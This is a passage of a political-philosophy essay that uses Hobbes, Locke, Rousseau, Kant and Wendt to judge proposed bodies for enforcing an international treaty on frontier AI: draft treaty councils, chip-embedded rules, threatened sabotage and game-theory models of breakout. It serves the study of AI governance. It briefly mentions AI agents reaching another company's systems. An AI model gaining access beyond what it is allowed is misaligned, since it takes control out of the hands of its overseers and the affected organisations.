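Charles Beitz, an American political philosopher, proposed a test of the analogy between persons and states in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979). He was arguing against people who infer from Hobbes that states have no moral duties to foreigners. For international relations to resemble Hobbes's state of nature, he says, states must be the main actors, and they must be close enough in power that the weakest can defeat the strongest. They must also be independent, meaning that each can run its internal affairs regardless of what the others do. And they must have no reliable expectation that others will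 follow rules of cooperation without a superior to enforce them. Beitz thinks world politics meets none of these four conditions. The result for frontier AI is more mixed.

States are not the only actors, since private companies train most frontier models. The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's systems was not an attack by any government. A developer may also publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, which lets anyone with suitable hardware run it. But states still matter most for coercion because they can overrule companies on their own territory, as the US government did when it made Anthropic suspend foreign access to two models. Unlike Hobbes's individuals, states have no single will. Arland's government might want to keep the treaty while its leading company pays lobbyists to push for withdrawal.

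The condition that states be independent of one another fails more clearly, at least for now. American firms design most of the leading AI chips, a Taiwanese company makes them, and a Dutch company builds the machines that print the finest circuits. China refines most of the world's rare-earth metals. This dependence gives states ways to hurt one another without war, which Hobbes's individuals mostly lack. But using them gives the victim a reason to become self-sufficient. China has responded to American chip controls by building up its own industry. If it succeeds, the two countries will be more like Hobbes's separate individuals than they were when Beitz wrote.

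Beitz points out that states follow many rules of trade, travel and diplomacy with no authority above them. *Hobbes on the International Rule of Law* (2014), an essay in *Ethics & International Affairs*, warns that such examples prove less than they seem to, because a state may comply for reasons unrelated to the law. But it adds that a government's obedience to its own domestic law is just as hard to explain. A court that rules against the head of the army has no army to enforce its ruling. A Hobbesian who thinks obedience always requires superior force has to explain why governments often obey such courts.

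Beitz's examples come mostly from areas where others soon notice a breach and can survive it. If one government mistreats an ambassador, the ambassador's government hears of it within days and can retaliate. If Arland secretly trains a model, its rivals may not find out until the model is finished. Beitz's evidence is therefore weakest for breakout, the violation that an AI treaty most needs to prevent.

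### Does a danger to everyone make states equal?

Hobbes's argument depends most on people being equally vulnerable, and states never have been. Bull, following Spinoza, notes that every person sleeps, falls ill and grows old, while a state can always keep somebody on guard. He also cites Clausewitz, who held that war never consists of a single blow and that a defeated state may recover. Some states are also more vulnerable than others. Great powers are safer than small ones, and islands have often been safer than countries with land borders.

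In an unfinished essay on the state of war, Rousseau wrote that nature limits inequality between men but not between states, since a state can keep growing until it has absorbed all the others. So a state can judge its safety only by comparing itself with its neighbours.

Most pairs of countries are very unequal in their ability to build frontier AI. The United States and China are much closer, if the small gap in the Arena ratings is any guide, and by Jaede's argument this should help to keep the peace between them. But equality helps an AI treaty less than it helped Hobbes's kings, who could count each other's forts, because neither country can see the other's unpublished algorithms. Rough equality may also be brief if AI systems speed up the design of their successors, because a small lead could then grow quickly.

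If a superintelligent system would kill everyone, as Scher fears, a great power's army, oceans and wealth would not protect its people. Americans would be as exposed to a reckless Chinese laboratory as the people of Arland would be, and a reckless American laboratory would endanger them just as much.

This would restore only half of Hobbes's equality, in which everyone can be killed and everyone can kill. Everyone might be a victim of uncontrolled AI, but only a few states could build it. Arland would have as much reason as Washington to want a common power, but almost no means of making Washington accept one. Still, Hobbes tolerated anarchy among states because governments kept their people safe, and under this danger they would no longer be doing so. The danger would also give mankind something like the outside enemy that Bull said it lacked.

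Nuclear weapons have already raised this question. Jaede notes that David Gauthier and Howard Warrender both considered whether the spread of these weapons could make states equally vulnerable. Bull answered that their spread had not, and that mutual deterrence had "operated to freeze the nuclear powers" in their posture as gladiators. Fear of death made anarchy seem safer, so the nuclear powers had less reason to leave it.

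Uncontrolled AI would differ from a nuclear arsenal because striking first would give no protection. In the earlier disarmament game, each side gains 1 by cheating, whatever the other does. Suppose cheating now means racing to build superintelligence, and a lone racer creates a 5 percent chance of a disaster in which each side loses 100. Breaking the agreement then brings a gain of 1 and an expected loss of 5, so neither side wants to break it, even without punishment. But if a government believes the chance of disaster is only 0.5 percent, its expected loss falls to 0.5, and it races.

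Even a frightened government may race if it expects its rival to. Suppose the rival has already created the 5 percent risk, and joining in raises it to 5.5 percent. The second state joins because its expected loss from doing so is 0.5 and its gain is 1. For restraint to last, each side must believe in the danger and believe that the other side does too, which requires agreement about facts but not about justice.

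Hobbes expected an alliance to break up when its members disagreed about who the enemy was, and governments now disagree about whether AI will ever become one. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But in a public debate in Toronto that year, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that AI poses no existential threat. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI, much as they have with earlier technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they recommend making societies more resilient rather than restricting who may build AI. Trump's claim that regulation could let China overtake America suggests that he fears losing the AI race more than the dangers of running it.

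### The society of states, and Locke's lions

Hobbes's main opponents in international theory deny that anarchy means war. Bull traces their view to Hugo Grotius, the early seventeenth-century Dutch jurist, who held that states already form a society. States trade, exchange ambassadors and follow laws even in wartime, partly because they have an interest in keeping the system going. Bull thinks much of this is true, but he also thinks that states remain rivals for security, gain and glory, and that a crisis exposes this rivalry.

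In *The Anarchical Society* (1977), Bull says the members of such a society are conscious of certain common interests and common values, regard the same rules as binding and take part in common institutions. The values can be few. He thinks every society needs some limits on violence, some assurance that people will keep their promises and some stability of possession. States with opposed ideas of government can want all three, which is evidence that a treaty may need a norm of promise-keeping but not a shared moral outlook.

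Bull remarks that Grotius's followers see the world much as John Locke saw the state of nature. In his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), Locke agrees with Hobbes that independent rulers have no common superior. But he thinks a moral law binds them anyway, and that everyone has a right to punish those who break it. He says a Swiss and an Indian who strike a bargain in the American woods must both keep it, because "truth and keeping of faith belongs to men, as men". Without a government, people lack a settled law, an impartial judge and, often, enough power to carry out a just sentence.

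Locke's idea of a common moral law excluded atheists. In *A Letter Concerning Toleration* he wrote that promises don't bind them because they don't fear God. The Chinese Communist Party requires its members to be atheists, so Locke might have refused to trust a treaty with China. Three centuries of agreements between governments with and without a religion suggest that he was wrong, though they don't show how reliably governments keep promises when breaking them would bring a decisive advantage.

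Locke's best-known objection to Hobbes is that nobody would escape from a state of nature by submitting to an unchecked ruler. He compares this to avoiding polecats and foxes and then feeling safe in the jaws of a lion. In his view, a person exposed to the arbitrary will of one man who commands 100,000 others is worse off than a person exposed to 100,000 separate men, who can't easily combine against him.

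This objection is stronger for states than for persons. Hobbes could tell an individual that almost any ruler is better than constant danger of violent death, but he couldn't say the same to a well-armed state, because he conceded that its people could live tolerably with no authority above it. The United States or China would therefore take on the full risk that the treaty body abuses its power, in exchange for protection from threats they can already live with. A government that believes AI threatens human extinction will see more reason to accept that risk, because it thinks the alternative is much worse than those threats.

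### Rousseau on a league with an army

In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre published a plan for perpetual peace in Europe. According to Rousseau's 1761 summary, the rulers of Europe would form a permanent league, guarantee one another's territories and thrones, and submit their disputes to a common assembly. If a ruler broke the treaty or refused a judgment, the league would declare him a public enemy, and the other rulers would fight him at their common expense until he gave in. Among older proposals, the plan is one of the closest to a treaty body that can coerce great powers.

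Saint-Pierre thought rulers would join the league out of self-interest once they saw how much war harmed them, so his plan didn't require them to be good. Rousseau, in a posthumously published *Judgement* on the plan, agrees that the league would serve their real interests, but he says rulers follow their apparent ones. In his view, they want more land abroad and more absolute power at home, and a common judge would obstruct both, so they would give up the benefits of peace to avoid having a superior.

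The argument that a slowdown needs no trust because reckless AI development endangers both countries resembles Saint-Pierre's. Rousseau would reply that a few leaders make the decision, not the countries as a whole, and that these leaders may value being ahead, or answering to nobody, more than reducing a risk they only half believe in.

Rousseau contrasts Saint-Pierre with King Henry IV of France, whose minister credited him with a similar plan. Henry spent years giving each prince a private reason to take part and built up an army, rather than relying on good arguments. An assassin killed him in 1610. Rousseau concludes that only a revolution could establish such a league, and he wonders whether the league would do more harm in a moment than it would prevent over centuries.

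He also doubts that the league could last if it protected only rulers. He writes that it could not protect princes from rebellion without also protecting their subjects from tyranny. This is a reason to think a coercive league needs some agreement about how states may treat their own people. An AI treaty could try to avoid the issue by not guaranteeing any government's survival, but it would then offer rulers less than Saint-Pierre did.

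### How Kant can want both devils and a league

Kant claims in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) that even a race of devils could set up a state, provided they were intelligent. Each devil wants laws for everyone else but secretly wants to exempt himself. Their constitution must make their selfish aims check one another, so that they behave in public as if they had no bad intentions. For example, a devil pays his taxes because the collector will fine him otherwise, and the collector doesn't steal because an auditor who wants his job would report him. On this view, a coercive order can be stable among agents with no moral standards.

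Kant too thinks that states are in a state of nature, and he grants that reason points towards the same solution for them, a world republic with public laws and the power to enforce them. But in the same essay he settles for a league of free states that prevents war and has no power to coerce its members.

The two positions are consistent because, in the passage about devils, Kant claims that the institutions of a single state could work without virtue, not that the devils would create them by agreement. He thinks that in practice a legal order begins with force. He can accept this among individuals because they have no lawful order to lose. States already have laws of their own, so he thinks they have outgrown anyone's right to force them under a wider constitution. A world republic would have to come from their free choice, and they don't want one.

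Kant also warns that if one power absorbed the rest, the resulting world monarchy would become a soulless despotism and finally collapse into anarchy, because laws lose their force as a government extends over more territory. The arrangement among the devils depends on rivals who keep one another in check, and a world monarch would have none.

Scholars disagree about whether Kant's preference for a league was final. Bull says Kant first supported world government and later a league. In *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004), Pauline Kleingeld argues that Kant saw the league as a step towards a federation with coercive powers, which states would have to join voluntarily.

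Because the league can't coerce its members, it needs another source of stability. Kant looks to trade and to republican government, by which he means representative government with separate legislative and executive powers. He argues that citizens who have to pay for a war will hesitate to start one. Bull notes that this gives Kant an answer to a problem in Hobbes's theory, which is how parties who can't cooperate could agree on an arrangement that would let them do so. Kant expects states to change internally before they reach such an agreement, whereas Hobbes did not think one kind of government behaved better abroad than another.

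So Kant's league may need more common ground than his state of devils does. The devils need only intelligence and a good constitution, but the league's members are all supposed to be republics. China's one-party state does not fit Kant's description of a republic. A treaty between the United States and China would therefore have to do without the main support Kant gave his league, or else add the coercion he left out.

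### Is a world state inevitable?

Alexander Wendt, a theorist of international relations, argues in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003) that anarchy among states will eventually produce a world state, which he defines as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. Two forces lead towards it. Individuals and groups want others to recognise them as equals with rights, and they will fight while they are denied that recognition. Meanwhile, competition between states makes weapons, and therefore war, more destructive. Wendt describes a path from a bare system of states to a society of states with shared rules, then to a world society that also protects individuals, then to collective security, and finally to a world state. Each earlier stage breaks down because it leaves some people unrecognised or some violence unrestrained.

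If he is right, a common authority can start to form without shared moral standards, because the struggle produces them along the way. Dangerous AI would be another technology that makes anarchy too harmful.

Vaughn Shannon objected in 2005 that Wendt leaves too little room for choice, since leaders can refuse recognition indefinitely or find ways of living with anarchy. The nuclear age supports this objection, because independent states have survived for eight decades alongside the most destructive weapons yet built. People may also get the recognition they want by having a state of their own, as many nationalists do, and a world state might take that away. Wendt's process also depends on people learning from damaging failures, and if a technology killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn. Even if a world state arrived in a century or two, it would not help officials who have to enforce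 a treaty in the next ten years.

### A body that rules one technology

The proposed AI treaty body would have power only over large-scale training and perhaps chips, while its members would keep their armies, courts and taxes. Locke and Kant would both find this easier to accept than a world government. Locke could regard the body as a trustee with a narrow task, whose members may take back its powers if it abuses them. His fear of a ruler more dangerous than the threats it guards against would return if the body trained frontier models itself while forbidding everyone else to do so. Kant's objection to despotism would also be much weaker, because the member states would remain strong enough to check the body. He would still insist that they join freely, and a right to shut down a member's data centre goes beyond any power he gave his league of states.

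Rousseau would expect a narrow mandate to help less than it seems to, because rulers would still have to give up some control over AI, which some of them believe will decide who is strongest. On Wendt's account, the mandate probably wouldn't stay narrow either. AI is useful in armies, banks, hospitals and laboratories, so a body that decides what counts as dangerous training would keep having to make decisions about all of them.

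If rough equality keeps states from attacking one another, as Jaede's reading of Hobbes suggests, the treaty body could be useful without needing to overpower any state. It could keep the leading powers roughly equal and show each that the other has not moved ahead. But its success would depend on a balance that it had only limited means to preserve.

Hobbes would doubt that anyone can be sovereign over one technology. He allowed for bodies with limited powers, and chapter 22 of the Renascence Editions text describes several, such as a company of merchants. If a member owes the company money, it can sue him, but only the state can seize his goods or imprison him, because the company would be judging its own case if it did so. An AI treaty body would resemble such a company, with a charter and a single line of business, but it would have no state above it to enforce its claims. Hobbes would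 call the body a league if a great power's army could keep its inspectors out. To be more than a league, it would have to be able to defeat that army, which would make it sovereign over everything else as well.

The chip supply might allow something in between. If no member could make advanced chips alone, and the body controlled who received them, it could punish even a great power by withholding chips, without needing an army. It would lose this leverage over any member that learned to make the chips itself.

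## Who would hold the enforcement power in the bodies now proposed?

An AI treaty has to specify who may order an inspection, who rules on a violation and who carries out the punishment.

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an agreement that answers these questions in unusual detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles, most with a commentary. It aims to stop everyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades, until it can be done safely. The researchers present the text as an illustration and concede that no government is ready to sign it.

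### A council of two

The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval in advance, and smaller ones don't. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement, because many of them are already in circulation. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times what the draft would allow. The company in Arland that split a run of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP into five would gain nothing, since each part would still be eight times the limit.

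To make the limits enforceable, the draft requires owners to keep any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴.

Two organs run the agreement. The Executive Council sets policy, approves surprise inspections and rules on violations. Its only initial members are the United States and China, and it acts by consensus, so neither can outvote the other. The Coalition Technical Body keeps the chip registers, coordinates monitoring and proposes rule changes, but any Council member can veto its decisions.

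The Director-General, who heads the technical body, can change the compute limits immediately on his own authority if delay would be dangerous. The change lasts thirty days unless the Council extends it. The Council can recall him, but that also takes consensus, so one superpower can't remove him if the other supports him.

Other countries have far less say. The Council may invite some of them to its discussions, and any of them may suggest amendments, but an amendment takes effect as soon as the Council's members agree on it. Arland could therefore be bound by rules it never accepted. Scher and colleagues argue that this concentration of power reflects geopolitical reality and keeps the agreement flexible. They think the Council may later admit other states with leverage over AI.

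The draft uses domestic enforcement, the first grade of coercion, throughout. Each government must stop illegal training on its territory and punish researchers who do forbidden work. The draft also includes some direct enforcement. Before a company anywhere may start a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, an American and a Chinese inspector must both be at the site and approve it in writing. A Chinese inspector could therefore refuse permission to OpenAI in California, and an American inspector could do the same to DeepSeek in Hangzhou. Neither could physically stop a company whose government told it to go ahead.

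### China suspects an American data centre

Suppose Chinese satellites notice a new power line running to a Nevada warehouse that the United States has never declared. Chinese analysts estimate that the building draws 35 megawatts, enough for about 50,000 H100s. At 40 percent of full speed, the chips would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in about 14 hours.

Under Article XI, on disputes, China first notifies Washington and the Council. Washington has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain the building. In five days the chips could do more than eight times the permitted amount of training. The drafters suspect that even this deadline is too long. But they set the limit below the scale at which they expect models to be dangerous, which would give China more time to respond. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit, would take these chips about two months.

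The United States replies that the warehouse is a military logistics centre and gives no details. China then asks for a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice. If the Council approves one, the host country must open the site within 24 hours, and foreign officials may meanwhile search vehicles that leave it. But approval requires consensus, and the United States is one of the Council's two members. The draft does not suspend the vote of a member under suspicion, so the United States can block the inspection. Even if it agreed to the visit, it could reject individual inspectors, because both the accuser and the accused must approve the team.

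The veto also covers findings of violation, so the Council cannot make one against the United States unless the United States agrees. Once the Council finds a violation, Article XI allows it to demand extra monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force.

China still has its own means of checking. The draft expects both powers to verify compliance independently, using their intelligence agencies, and requires the technical body to pass on everything it learns, unfiltered. The draft also commits the United States not to interfere with Chinese satellites or hide anything from them, and it protects American whistleblowers who reveal a secret site. China could learn a great deal about declared data centres this way, but it would learn less about what is inside an undeclared warehouse in Nevada.

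China could also treat the refusal as evidence, but it would be ambiguous. For example, Chinese officials might initially think there is a 20 percent chance that the building is illegal. They might also believe that a guilty American government would refuse an inspection 90 percent of the time, and that an innocent one would refuse 30 percent of the time to protect military secrets. The refusal would then raise their estimate of the chance of guilt to 43 percent (0.18 divided by 0.18 + 0.24). China would be much more worried, but would still think the United States was probably innocent.

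Beijing can respond peacefully. Its inspectors can withhold approval from every American training run above 10²² FLOP, and its government can restrict exports of rare-earth metals. But withholding approval works only while Washington respects the inspectors' refusal, and a government that is already cheating may ignore it.

### When one state may strike alone

Article XII authorises "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. A single state may take them if it has "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement, and if the action is necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, it should first try sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. Either superpower could also veto that appeal. The article doesn't require the Council's permission, so China could lawfully attack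 the warehouse in Nevada after the Council had failed to agree to inspect it.

The draft narrows China's discretion in one respect. Article II presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is aiming at superintelligence, so a state cannot defend itself by denying an intention that nobody could prove. Hobbes would approve, because this replaces a dispute about intentions with a factual question about how many operations the chips performed. But somebody still has to answer that question and decide whether the evidence is credible and the response proportionate. In the Nevada case, China would decide all of this for itself, as people do in Hobbes's state of nature.

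The Council reviews every Protective Action afterwards, but China and the United States both sit on it, so China could block a finding that its strike was unjustified and the United States could block a finding that it was justified. Under the draft, the parties are also asked not to retaliate against "measured" actions that meet its requirements. After a Chinese strike on Nevada, the American government would have to judge, in the immediate aftermath, whether an attack on its own building was measured.

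Scher and colleagues spell this out because they think a clear warning deters better than the implicit threat of force in other treaties. They also point out that no agreement can stop a state from taking action it considers vital to its security. An explicit rule does have the advantage that Washington would know in advance what might provoke an attack. Under the draft, China would have to publish its purpose, name its targets and state the conditions for stopping, and it could not use the strike as a pretext for conquest. These terms could keep a limited attack from growing into a war, provided both governments still care about the agreement at that point.

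The same articles are much more effective against Arland. If Washington and Beijing both suspect it, they can order an inspection, find a violation and call for sanctions, and Arland has no vote to block them. They can also stop its chip imports. But if Arland is a close ally of the United States, Washington may use its veto to protect Arland, as it would to protect itself. The draft therefore gives the Council strong powers only over weak states that have no protector.

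### Leaving the agreement

A party may withdraw with twelve months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Arms treaties commonly let a state make this decision for itself. It is less common to require, as this treaty does, that the state spend the year either transferring control of its large groups of chips and its chipmaking equipment to someone the Council approves, or making them permanently unusable. After it leaves, the other parties may still attack it if they find evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

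Arland's position is close to that of Hobbes's dissenter, who remains in a state of war if he refuses the common authority. Arland can leave, but it gives up advanced AI and gains no protection from attack. If the United States gave notice and kept its chips, however, China would have to take them by force or accept the breach. The drafters acknowledge this problem, noting that sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme after it withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

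They mention stronger arrangements that they left out of the text. The two powers could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's data centres. Chips could require regular licences from several states, or the parties could put important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them. Any of these would make it harder for a superpower to leave, but would also require it to accept a serious vulnerability in peacetime, when it has the least reason to do so.

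### A council that can outvote the accused

A related draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, handles the Nevada problem differently. It accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its rules on disputes, force and withdrawal are almost the same. But its Executive Council has fifteen members, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten others elected for two years. The council approves challenge inspections by majority vote, with no veto, so China and seven other members could have the warehouse inspected even if the United States objected.

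This is much closer to Hobbes's common judge, because the accused can't block a ruling by disagreeing with it. A majority can also decide that an attack was unnecessary, even if the attacker objects. But this judge still has no army. If American guards turned the inspectors away at the gate, the Council would have to ask its members to respond.

Majority rule has other drawbacks for the great powers. Eight countries with little AI industry could order visits to American military sites, up to the draft's limit of twenty inspections a year in any one country. The agency would also keep information about declared training runs to itself unless it found a violation, so China would depend more on the agency's judgement and less on its own. Scher and colleagues chose vetoes and independent verification because they wanted to give each superpower assurance while limiting its autonomy as little as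 possible. Locke's warning about the lion helps to explain why each government may prefer a weak judge it can block to a strong one that might side with its rival.

### The binding regulator that had to wait

Proposals for a stronger body predate the current alarm about superintelligence. Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020) suggested an International Artificial Intelligence Organization in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution*. They argue that a body with binding power to make rules, settle disputes and enforce its decisions would be better suited to the task. Violations would be hard to detect, and AI could shift the balance of power so much that states would be strongly tempted to cheat.

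But they regard consensus on such a body as "off the table". States would be reluctant to give up control over a technology with military uses, and nobody yet knew exactly what the organisation should regulate. So they recommend starting with an informal organisation that issues guidelines and non-binding standards. It might acquire stronger powers once governments had found common ground.

Erdélyi and Goldsmith use a distinction from legal scholarship, in which law is "hard" to the extent that its rules are precise, they bind the parties, and a third party has authority to interpret and apply them. The Institute's draft is hard in the first two respects because it sets exact limits and binding duties. It is soft in the third when the United States or China is accused, because no third party can rule against either.

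The 2020 paper also gives a reason to think that a coercive body needs some shared standards. National officials, judges and companies have to carry out international rules, and they do so half-heartedly if the rules conflict with local values. Erdélyi and Goldsmith conclude that coercion destroys a rule's legitimacy and that changes forced on a weak state are symbolic and short-lived. This is plausible for rules that need willing cooperation every day, such as standards for fair hiring software, but less convincing for a ban on large training runs. If Arland can't buy chips, it can't train a frontier model, whatever its officials think of the rule.

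### Rules built into the chips

Some researchers would take this idea further and have the hardware itself enforce the limits. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", describe AI chips with a second, tamper-resistant processor that checks what the AI chip is doing. In the milder version, this guarantee processor only produces proof of how the owner has used the chip, and governments respond to violations by other means. In the stronger version, it also contains a set of rules and blocks any computation that breaks them.

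A chip could, for example, stop when a training run reached 10²⁴ FLOP. The limit would take effect without a court verdict or a government willing to impose a penalty, much as a speed limiter keeps a lorry from exceeding 90 kilometres an hour. But a chip can enforce only rules that can be checked from technical data. It can count operations, but it often can't detect whether someone will use the results to cure a disease or spread one. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect even the strong version to need some inspections and human judgement.

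The rules would have to change as AI changes. In the basic design, a few major states or blocs act as approvers of any change. Each holds a secret digital key, and the manufacturer builds a matching public key into every chip. The chip accepts new rules only if all the approvers have signed them with their secret keys, so any approver can veto a change. Smaller states might share one key, which would give them a joint veto.

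Each version of the rules also expires, perhaps after three months, so that owners have to install the latest one. A chip whose rules have expired locks down, or falls back to a basic set that allows only small or harmless computations. One approver could therefore refuse to sign new rules until the others met its demands. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie would let some fraction of the approvers extend the old rules.

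With only two approvers, either way of setting that fraction carries a risk. If an extension needs both signatures, China can shut down every controlled chip in the world, including its own, by refusing to sign. If it needs only one, the United States could agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres. A third approver would help, because any two could then extend the rules without the other. But two approvers could refuse together and demand concessions from the third.

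The two powers would have to trust the chips as well as the rules, and each would worry that the other had hidden a weakness in the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest using two guarantee processors, one from each side, and locking the chip if their results differ. Or each side could build the protective casing for the other's chips, which would give it a good reason to make the casing strong. Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in a thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 sabotaged chips, and a chance of over 99 percent if there were 5,000 sabotaged chips.

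A chip-making state can eventually escape these controls by manufacturing ordinary AI chips again and gradually replacing the restricted ones. The other approvers would probably have time to respond, because a new supply takes time to build. Aarne and Petrie suggest that governments could deliberately keep the supply chain divided so that no state could leave alone in this way. But the most important factories are in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as part of China, so the two powers might not agree for long about who controls them.

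A state could also look for a flaw that lets it switch off the rules on its existing chips, then refuse to sign the update that would fix the flaw, while the restrictions still bound everyone else. Aarne and Petrie therefore think the milder version, which only verifies compliance, might be more stable. Under that version, China could resume its own training as soon as it detected cheating. If its chips enforced the rules automatically, it would first have to find a way to remove the restrictions, while the cheater's lead grew. Aarne and Petrie would prefer automatic enforcement only if a cheater could win or cause a catastrophe within hours, which they considered implausible in 2025.

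### Threatened sabotage without a treaty

The last design has no international body. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state seeking dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run. If those failed, it could attack power supplies or bomb the data centre. States would hold back because they expected to lose whatever they built.

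Such a regime requires no shared idea of justice, and nobody has to obey a foreign official. In the Nevada case China would act much as it would under Article XII, but with less information. It would have no register of lawful data centres, so it might attack a harmless building. Without an agreed limit on training, Washington might exceed what China would tolerate without knowing it. An American government that had never agreed to such attacks would also find it easier to call one an act of war.

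Aarne and Petrie describe a similar but less violent regime, in which each bloc can disable much of the other's computing power by refusing to renew its operating licences. They expect the blocs to use this power mostly for bargaining. A country that was falling behind could threaten to disable the leader's chips unless the leader slowed down or shared its technology. This threat is more believable than a threat to bomb Nevada because carrying it out would kill nobody, but it works only on chips that contain the licensing mechanism.

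### Whose will gives way?

The table compares these designs with three of the conditions a Hobbesian would set and the three grades of coercion. It omits the condition that members must value survival enough for threats to move them, because no drafter can ensure that. For the binding regulator, the table shows the stronger body that Erdélyi and Goldsmith thought might become possible later.

| | US-China council | Fifteen-member council | Binding regulator | Rules in chips | Threatened sabotage |
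|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final judge | Yes for other states; none between the two powers | Yes, by majority | Yes, in principle | The chip, for rules it can check | None |
| Force no member can match | No | No | Not specified | Only while nobody can bypass or replace the chips | No |
| No exit by own choice | Exit allowed, at the cost of all large chip clusters | Same | Not specified | Slow exit through new chips | Nothing to leave |
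| Domestic enforcement | Yes | Yes | Likely | Less necessary | No duty to enforce |
| Direct enforcement on developers | Inspectors can refuse permission | Agency can refuse permission | Possible | Automatic | Sabotage by a foreign state |
| Enforcement against states | Council against weak states; single states against anyone | Council can condemn anyone; members must act | Possible on paper | Limits apply to states too | Single states against anyone |

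For the most part, the bodies in the two draft treaties could coerce companies and weak states, while the United States and China could be coerced only by each other. The fifteen-member council differs in that it can condemn a superpower, but it would then need a state strong enough to act on the verdict. If the offender is the United States, that state would most likely be China. The binding regulator might do better, but nobody has explained where it would get the power to enforce its rules.

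The claim credits the drafts with too much when a weak state has a powerful ally. Under the council of two, an American ally is almost as safe from punishment as America is. The claim is also less accurate for chips with built-in rules. Normally, those chips would restrain a laboratory in California even if the President wanted its work to continue, without any action by China. The United States would have consented when it signed the rules and let the chips into its data centres, and it couldn't withdraw that consent overnight. As long as the locks hold, this design comes closer than the others to Hobbes's sovereign.

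## When can a treaty hold with no sovereign above it?

The neighbours who agreed to disarm both cheated because they decided only once and had no later dealings to lose. Governments deal with each other for decades. If each expects the other to stop cooperating after a breach, both may keep a treaty that nobody enforces from above. Game theorists call an agreement self-enforcing when each party prefers to keep it, given how the others would respond to a breach. The parties need no common judge or shared morality, but the loss of future cooperation has to outweigh the gain from cheating, and with AI that gain could be enormous.

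### Repeated dealings in place of a ruler

Suppose the United States and China decide every six months whether to respect a limit on AI training. In each round, a state gets T if it cheats while the other complies, R if both comply, and P if both race, where T > R > P. The next round matters d times as much as the present one, where d is below 1 because leaders care less about the distant future and because the treaty might end for unrelated reasons. In each round of cheating, the other side has a chance q of noticing. Once it notices, both race forever.

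A state that always complies gets R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d). If it cheats for one round, it gains T − R immediately. But with probability q it loses R − P in every later round, a loss worth d(R − P)/(1 − d) today. Complying is at least as good as cheating when q times this loss is no smaller than the gain. Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives the condition:

d·q·(R − P) ≥ (1 − d)·(T − R)

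With T = 10, R = 6, P = 2 and d = 0.9, the left side is 3.6q and the right side is 0.4, so q must be at least about 0.11. Inspectors with only a one-in-nine chance of detecting a violation in any round would be enough to deter two wholly selfish states from cheating.

The result depends heavily on patience. If d falls to 0.7, q has to be at least 0.43. If d is 0.5, inspectors would have to catch every cheat, and below that even perfect inspection would not be enough. A president with two years left in office may have a low d, and so may any leader who expects AI to settle the contest between the two countries soon.

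Meeting this condition shows only that the treaty can last. A race can last too, because neither state gains by stopping alone if both are already racing. The states need some way to stop together, such as an agreed date, and a limit clear enough that each can tell when the other has crossed it.

### Breakout

In this calculation, a cheat gains 4 per round until the other side notices. A successful breakout, however, ends the game. Suppose each round of cheating has a chance w of producing a decisive lead, worth W, after which the winner can ignore how others respond. This is the Foole's best case, a single breach that makes the cheat too strong to need allies.

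Let q = 0.5 and w = 0.2, with the other numbers unchanged. Complying for ever is worth 60. A state that cheats for one round gets 10 at once and has a one-in-five chance of winning W. If it doesn't win, it is equally likely to face a permanent race worth 20 or to escape notice and return to a treaty worth 60. These two outcomes average 40, or 36 after discounting by d. Cheating is therefore worth 10 + 0.2W + 0.8 × 36, which is more than complying is worth if W exceeds 106.

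The table shows how large W must be before cheating pays, for different chances of detection and breakout.

| Chance of detection per round | 5% chance of breakout | 20% chance of breakout | 50% chance of breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 145 | 70 | 55 |
| 50% | 316 | 106 | 64 |
| 90% | 590 | 164 | 78 |

Better inspection raises the figure from 145 to 590 when breakout is slow, but only from 55 to 78 when it is fast, because the cheat has often won before anyone can respond. This supports the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's choice to set training limits low enough to make breakout slow.

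Whether a treaty can hold also depends on whether a lead in AI would be decisive. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that racing is self-defeating if states believe it would be. A rival that expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage may see an attempt to build it as a threat to its existence and attack. A government has to weigh that risk against the prize. If the attempt were equally likely to end in a victory worth 200 or a war worth −200, its expected value would be zero. The argument is weakest for a secret project, because a rival may not notice it in time.

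### What is victory worth?

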